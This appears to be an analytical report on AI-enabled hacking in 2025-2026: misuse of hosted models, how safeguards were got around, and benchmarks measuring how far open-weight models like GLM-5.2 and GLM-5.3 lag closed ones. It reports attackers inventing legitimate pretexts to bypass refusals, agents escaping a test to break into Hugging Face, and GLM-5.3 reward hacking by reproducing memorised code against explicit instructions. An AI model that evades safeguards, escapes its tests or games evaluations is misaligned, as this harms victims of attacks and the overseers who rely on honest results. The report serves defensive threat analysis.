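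Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also began drafting a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what other available tools can do scores 0, however well it works. All the models Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report that had led to the government's order.

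Anthropic had an interest in a scale that would make its own incident look minor, but the principle is sensible. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today, because any scanner can detect the flaw. By the same reasoning, a closed model's safeguards protect less as downloadable models catch up with it, even if nobody breaks the safeguards.

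The September cases show a weakness in hosted safeguards. Attackers used Anthropic's older models for weeks or longer to write exploits, steal passwords and spread through networks, all of which Fable's classifiers should block. Guru and colleagues wrote in June that Anthropic had introduced real-time blocking on its most capable models. An attacker blocked on those models can try an older Anthropic model or a competitor's.

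In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers mostly making up legitimate-sounding reasons for their requests, much as GTG-1002 had done. This often works because security research and attack preparation look so alike. Google saw no breakthrough in bypassing the core protections of frontier models.

The safeguards on the newest models therefore appear to have kept their most dangerous abilities away from known attackers, at least for the first few months. On the models most people could use, Anthropic more often cut attackers off after they had taken the data. Cutting them off then can still limit a campaign, and it gives investigators information to pass on to victims, but attackers keep what the model has already produced. In a case from the same September report, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The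 system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

### What each company can see

Anthropic and OpenAI know most about what people type into their own products. Google also owns Mandiant, which organisations hire to investigate break-ins, so it sometimes sees attacks that used another developer's AI.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Well-known criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped them in time. The exploit was much less elaborate than the browser exploits Mythos Preview had written, and Google did not connect it to any restricted model.

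Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model because the code was written like a textbook, with long explanations, and included an invented severity rating. It did not think the model was Gemini. The evidence did not show which company had developed the model, so the developer may never have noticed the misuse.

Mandiant also investigated a break-in from the second quarter of 2026 in which a criminal combined an AI coding chatbot with a set of written instructions for agents. The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours and stole thousands of login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said it was now safe to assume that all attackers used AI in some way. But SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google's research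 described an incremental shift, not a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

OpenAI's reports are less alarming. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, found that attackers used OpenAI's models to speed up old methods and did not gain new offensive abilities. The cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, are mostly scams and influence operations, and none is labelled as a network intrusion. This doesn't necessarily mean that hackers avoided ChatGPT, because each company decides what to investigate and which cases to publish, and OpenAI's cases predate most of the events in Anthropic's September report.

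Microsoft runs email and cloud services for many of the organisations that attackers want to enter, so it often sees attacks from the victims' side. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi operation in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft could describe how the malware reached guests, and Anthropic how the operator had used AI to prepare and run the campaign. Part of the Russian case therefore has a second source, which the espionage campaign of 2025 never had in public.

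OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that malicious use of AI is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. An attacker might plan with one model, write code with another and run the attack with a third. Each company would then see something fairly innocent, or would underestimate how much AI had contributed overall. The same attacker could also appear in several companies' reports under different names, so adding up their totals would count some groups more than once.

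The companies' interests also affect which cases they publish. All of them sell security products or AI models for defenders, which gives them a reason to publish alarming cases, but they also have a reason to keep quiet about failures of their own safeguards. Nobody outside the companies can tell which reason is stronger. A rise in reported cases may mean that there are more attacks, that the companies are looking harder, or that they have become more willing to publish.

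The largest gap concerns downloaded models, because their developers receive no logs. In September, Google reported that it suspected a Chinese-linked group, UNC6508, of breaking into organisations' cloud systems and running an open-weight model there. This would have hidden the group's use of the model from every AI company and spared it from paying for hardware. Google could learn of it only because it investigates break-ins as well as misuse of its own model. Public records of the first known use of a capability are therefore likely to over-represent closed models, whose owners can watch for misuse. An attacker who switched from Claude to a downloaded model would disappear from Anthropic's figures even if the attacks continued.

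## June to August 2026: the first public measurements of the open-weight lag

An attacker who switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one escapes the developer's monitoring but usually gets a weaker model. In 2026 researchers began publishing measurements of how much weaker downloadable models were at hacking. AISI released its first public comparison in July, after testing GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model.

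Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Commey notes that Hugging Face's investigators used it to analyse the July break-in after hosted models refused.

### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

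AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, released in the spring. It measured individual skills with 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code.

| Level | Who can typically solve the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
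| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | Ten years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that allowed comparison with older results. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task.

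GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the same chart a little less favourably and puts V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

To see whether the models could combine these skills, AISI had them attempt its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

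GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on the network must therefore have been more than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

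AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track during a long job. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, gives some support to the pattern, though not necessarily to his explanation. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.2 did better on short technical tasks than on attacks with several stages or open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

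The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' services, so its actual costs may have differed.

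For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. That would help someone trying the same simple attack on many organisations, but it would help less against a single network if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

### From scores to months

Such results imply a capability lag, which is the time between the open-weight model's release and that of the newest leading closed model it matches. Epoch AI dates Opus 4.5 to 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026.

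| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Days between releases | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 131 | 4.3 months |
| Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 204 | 6.7 months |

The same model's lag thus differs by more than two months depending on the test. The shorter lag is relevant to flaw-finding, and the longer one to unattended intrusions.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. The calculation above uses the day the open-weight model came out, when the lag is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 26 July, the day before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the best downloadable model was still roughly equal to a model from 5 February, and the lag on the short tasks had grown from 4.3 months to 5.6.

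AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it did those tests internally and has not published them in detail. The gap probably narrowed, but the 2026 figure comes from only two models, which is too few to establish a trend.

Distillation may have contributed. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 could be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

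### A match with February's models, not with April's

GLM-5.2 was "four months behind" in the sense that it matched a model from before the jump of April 2026. When its weights came out, it was still far behind the best models of the day, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were already ten weeks and almost eight weeks old.

CAISI's scores give an idea of how far open-weight models lag. Its ExploitBench test uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' scripts. The model receives a vulnerable version and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking control. Another test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking-competition exercises.

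| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hardest set) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

AISI's short tasks could not have measured this gap well because they had become too easy for the best closed models. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest of these tasks, and AISI reported that GPT-5.5 matched it with no token limit.

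Open-weight models lagged furthest behind in writing exploits, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had rarely managed to write exploits for Firefox, and by June no open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview.

If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against that kind of forecast because its results came from models that had caught up with ordinary progress, and the same lag might not hold after a sudden jump. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August, within the forecast period (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

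### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together while it was available only on Moonshot's servers. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on every test. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly above its score in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

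But K3 did not achieve *arbitrary code execution*, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20. K3 could get part of the way to a working browser exploit, but it could not complete the last part, which is what makes an exploit valuable.

In one of its ten runs, K3 completed the whole attack on the network. The network was again undefended, and its builders had made sure it could be breached. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April.

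K3's lag therefore depends heavily on what one counts as catching up:

- By average progress on the network, K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April tests. Counting to the release of K3's weights, that is a lag of 5.7 months.
- If one complete attack is enough, the comparison is with Mythos Preview, which first managed it in April. The lag is then just over three and a half months. A single success in ten attempts is thin evidence.
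- On full browser exploits, K3 had not caught up with the models of April at all.

The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is more uncertain than their estimates for other models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the licence for the weights places obligations on companies that sell access to the model. That may limit who hosts K3 commercially, but it is unlikely to deter criminals.

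### Other estimates

CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with older models by combining several tests into one score. It used *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. On the scale it uses for its charts, 400 additional points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty would therefore have odds of ten to one, and would solve the task about 91% of the time. This method can compare models that took partly different tests.

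On this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, as it was on AISI's short tasks, and similar to GPT-5.2 in general ability. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, so GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months in general ability, longer than it did in hacking.

The formula assumes that one number describes a model's ability, which doesn't quite fit the scores above. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the competition exercises but scored well below it on ExploitBench. No single ranking can match both results, so a combined score hides differences that matter to an attacker who needs one particular skill.

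The safety research company Lyptus Research measured *time horizons*, using a method from the non-profit METR. Time horizons are the same kind of estimate as AISI's task lengths, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, and horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

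Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model released on 11 February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier (*Import AI 452*). If the length of the tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, GLM-5 can handle tasks about half as long.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind closed models in general ability by an average of four months over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. A statistical tie again counted as catching up, which here meant that the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations with resampled test results. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

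| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4.3 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | 6.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |

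The lag Epoch AI measured had grown slightly since its October 2025 study, while the lag AISI measured had shrunk. The results are compatible because Epoch AI measured general ability, and its study period ended before GLM-5.2 came out. Epoch AI's October cyber index, which put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, uses a different set of tests from either measurement.

### Why the estimates differ

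One reason is that developers could have seen some tests beforehand but not others. A company can tune its model to do well on published tests. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers do more of this tuning.

In CAISI's programming tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On a private test that CAISI had written, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. CAISI had noticed something similar with DeepSeek V4, which was roughly level with leading American models on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but behind on others that CAISI had committed to in advance. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in general ability, according to Digital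 Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public, so GLM-5.2 may have practised on them, and CAISI's estimate of its lag in hacking may be too short. But private tests do not always favour closed models. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, which came out two months after Opus 4.6, beat it on ten unpublished scenarios built from flaws the testers had found themselves, including one at a large American bank. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result rules out the idea that GLM-5.1's good scores came only from practising on public tests.

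The number of tokens matters even more. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. By Lyptus's trend, that increase is worth about ten months of progress, much more than the lag Lyptus was trying to measure. The longest task listed in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, takes a person 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation.

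AISI found that raising the token limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needs more money to do this, but no extra skill. AISI says recent models gain disproportionately from a larger budget, so a test with a low limit may understate the open-weight lag that a well-funded attacker would face.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try to get the best out of a model. AISI made no special effort to do so for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without an answer format Z.ai had recommended.

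The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Graphistry and another security company, Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 to be on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. In Graphistry's test, it solved 28 of 59 exercises, as many as some closed models. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that Claude Opus solved 35 when connected to Graphistry's own agent software. Attackers also build such software, as the espionage group of 2025 did, and can attach it to a downloaded model.

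Outsiders can compare only the models they have access to, and AI companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results, so it may understate the true gap. This limitation matters less for defenders, because they can't use withheld models either.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

Safeguards barely hindered any of these tests. AISI reported that V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved analysing programs without their source code, but that these refusals did not prevent the evaluation. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network.

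The French non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test on it.

CAISI's results were more mixed. It sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and often made the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a victim. Its refusals seem to have depended more on stated malicious intent, which an attacker can leave out, than on the task itself.

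These findings complicate the idea of a lag. CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so its scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. For an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards on Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 may be more useful, even though it is weaker. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made the same point, saying that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk".

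How much this matters depends on the attacker. The groups that Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 had already got hosted Claude models to help them, often by posing as security testers, so they gained little from a model that wouldn't refuse. An attacker less skilled at getting around a hosted model's safeguards, or less willing to be monitored, could download a model in June with roughly the hacking skills of February's best closed model.

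## August to October 2026: GLM-5.3 and the tests of what it could do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. The company said it would hold back the new model's weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards, because it was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of October, at least five outside organisations had published tests of the model. Three of them ranked it the strongest open-weight model for hacking so far, but they disagreed on how far it was behind the closed models.

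### Two weeks between the model and its weights

Customers could use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers from the start, through a subscription or a paid API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai released the weights later. Axios reported that Z.ai also set up a tiered programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

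*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a rather promotional article that uses Z.ai's Chinese name, lists the partners as researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security firms and labs, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It says the trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. More than 1,000 were serious, but the sources disagree on how serious. Axios, citing Z.ai's disclosure site, calls them critical and high, while the promotional article calls them medium-to-high. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers.

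A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. The researcher saw it as a sign that risk management in China was maturing (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

Two weeks was a very short head start for defenders. Maintainers who received Anthropic's reports that spring took about two weeks on average to fix one serious flaw, and users then had to install the fix. A developer can do more in two weeks to test its safeguards, but Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once it released the weights.

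On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and according to the DeepLearning.AI article, agents it was testing on an exploit-writing benchmark had escaped from the test and broken into Hugging Face. This was the July break-in that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2.

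Z.ai then published the weights. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 *quantizations*, compressed versions that need less memory. One organisation may download a model many times, so the download figure is not a count of users. The full model has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about 753 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. For hosted access, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with the $25 and $125 that Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview.

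### What CyberGym and ExploitBench measure

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with its predecessor and with several competitors. These are the scores on the three hacking tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
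| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks solved out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

The card labels the Anthropic column as Fable 5, the restricted public version of Mythos 5, but the DeepLearning.AI article gives the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores for Mythos 5. The scores seem more likely to be from Mythos 5, because Fable's classifiers pass requests for exploits to Opus 4.8, which scored only 40% on ExploitBench.

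CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws in real programs. The model receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. This skill is useful because security teams need to confirm that a reported flaw is real before fixing it, but it differs from searching a large program for a flaw that nobody has described. A crash also doesn't prove that a vulnerability is usable. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, notes that the paper introducing CyberGym reports 759 raw crashes, which yielded only 9 confirmed zero-days after human review.

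News coverage emphasized GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym, but the model led Mythos 5 by only 0.7 percentage points. Sampling error alone is nearly two points in either direction for a single run of 1,507 tasks. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, so the test no longer distinguishes the best models well.

ExploitBench, the Chrome test that CAISI had given GLM-5.2, separates them much better. It gives partial credit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% does not mean it wrote finished exploits for 54% of the flaws. The test also gives the model the flaw, covers only one component of one browser, and ends when the attacker can run code there. A real attacker would usually still have to escape the browser's sandbox and then deal with a whole network.

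Z.ai ran these tests itself, but its ExploitBench figures for other models are close to the American government's. CAISI had measured 38.1% for Opus 4.8, and 32% for Kimi K3 in its joint assessment with AISI. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%. If Z.ai's figure for its own model is as accurate, GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, but remained far behind the best closed models of August.

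ExploitGym, which also requires working exploits, has time limits that favour fast models. Z.ai calculated each model's time from the number of tokens it produced and its typical speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and K3 solved 36. K3 needs almost six hours to produce the roughly 830,000 tokens that GLM-5.3 can produce in two, and with a six-hour limit it solved 70. Much of GLM-5.3's lead at two hours therefore came from speed, but it was still clearly ahead when the two models could produce about the same amount of text. Speed also helps attackers, especially when they are trying to exploit a flaw before defenders patch it.

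### The outside assessments

| Who tested GLM-5.3 | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 September | Overall hacking ability | About four months behind leading US models |
| Anthropic, 29 September | Developing working exploits | Succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview |
| Epoch AI, 16 October | Position on an index of hacking ability | Six to seven months behind closed models |
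| Irregular, late October | 13 multi-stage attacks in simulated networks | Completed three at least once |

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet released for cybersecurity tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Its estimate of a four-month lag was close to the 4.3 months implied by its assessment of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from before the jump in April. Four months before the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due, falls after that jump, when GPT-5.5 had just come out and Mythos Preview was three weeks old.

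Anthropic tested the skill that had worried it most in April, building complete exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as strong at this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The difference between its 12% success rate and Mythos Preview's 14% matters little to an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time with GLM-5.3 and 78% of the time with Mythos Preview. Some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so repetition helps less than this suggests, but the two models would still be close.

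Epoch AI estimated a longer lag than CAISI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's general index, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the end of August gives late January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. This suggests that GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with the April jump overall, whereas CAISI's estimate implies that it roughly had. The two or three months between the estimates therefore matter more than they would in a period of steady progress.

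Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Z.ai's account of the improvement but does not establish how close GLM-5.3 comes to the closed models.

Irregular, which had also tested GLM-5.2, ran the test of GLM-5.3 that was closest to a real intrusion. It downloaded the published version and ran it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a way in, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios, in which it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, coordinated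 work across several machines and extracted the target data. It also wrote its own scripts and repaired them when they broke.

GLM-5.3's result was the best that Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical. GLM-5.3 was following a progression that Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That suggests this kind of ability took more than eight months to get from a closed model to a downloadable one, longer than either CAISI's or Epoch AI's estimate.

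### Close to Mythos Preview on one test and far behind on another

Part of the contradiction arises because the comparisons use different closed models. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview from April. Z.ai's own table compares it with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and AsiaOne compared it with the still newer GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview and still be well behind the newer models. The comparison with Mythos Preview is the relevant one for judging whether that model's abilities had spread, but the others matter more to a defender who hopes to stay ahead of attackers by using the best closed model available.

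The tests also differ in how many steps in a row a model must get right. If an attack has 20 steps that all have to work, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete 82% of such attacks, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will complete only 36%. On a test of single steps, the two models would look almost equal. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their results won't match these figures exactly, but small weaknesses still add up over a long operation. The same pattern had appeared in June, when GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's short tasks than on its simulated network.

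Writing an exploit is a fairly self-contained task. The model is given the program to attack and often the flaw to use, and it can test its work as many times as needed. In one of Irregular's scenarios, it must instead choose each step with incomplete information, and an early mistake may ruin everything that follows. GLM-5.3 could therefore be nearly as useful as Mythos Preview to a skilled attacker who only needs an exploit, but much less useful to a beginner who wants the model to run the whole attack.

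Familiarity with the test material can also distort the results. In another evaluation, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Even without internet access during a test, a model can find a planted flaw by comparing the program with a memorised original. This method cannot find a real zero-day, because the original already contains the flaw. In some runs, the memorised code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so this does not show that GLM-5.3 alone was overrated.

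GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had explicitly told it not to, and its answers were still correct. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score by breaking a rule essential to the task. A test that checks only the answers would miss it. It is also a problem for network defenders and attackers who let the model work unattended.

### How the safeguards held

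Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two measures work only when the model runs on Z.ai's servers. The training is part of the weights, but users who host the model themselves can get around it, as CAISI had warned about GLM-5.2.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

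Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued since April that powerful cyber models need restrictions, so it had an interest in both results of that comparison. It also chose the attacks, and it knows its own safeguards far better than anyone else's. In the campaigns it had reported earlier that month, attackers had used hosted Claude models for weeks, often older versions with weaker protection. The failure of certain simple attacks against Claude therefore doesn't show that its safeguards would stop a determined group.

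The result for GLM-5.3 has better support. Irregular, which has no rival model to sell, reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in the 13 scenarios. Irregular did not have to defeat any safeguards. GLM-5.2 had likewise refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks. Fine-tuning could also remove the remaining refusals, though it would require more hardware for a model this large than it did for Llama 2.

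Stronger refusals would probably have delayed unskilled users of the hosted version. For the downloaded version, the decision to publish the weights of a model that could do this work mattered more than refusals. Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", justifying the decision by the benefit to defenders.

### More training for the same base model

The speed of the improvement surprised even some people who follow Chinese AI closely. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, describes "going through some of the same denial" about how Chinese labs keep pace. Z.ai has been releasing models since 2022, so it has had time to build experience. It released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

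Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, with the same architecture, so it skipped *pre-training*, the long first stage of learning from text that a new model usually requires. The company says every gain came from *post-training*, the further training that follows. In less than two months, this more than doubled the score on ExploitBench and more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours.

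The main method was *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the result, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents modelled these environments on real software projects and wrote exercises for each one, including some that took days to complete. A separate agent checked that each exercise was solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted it.

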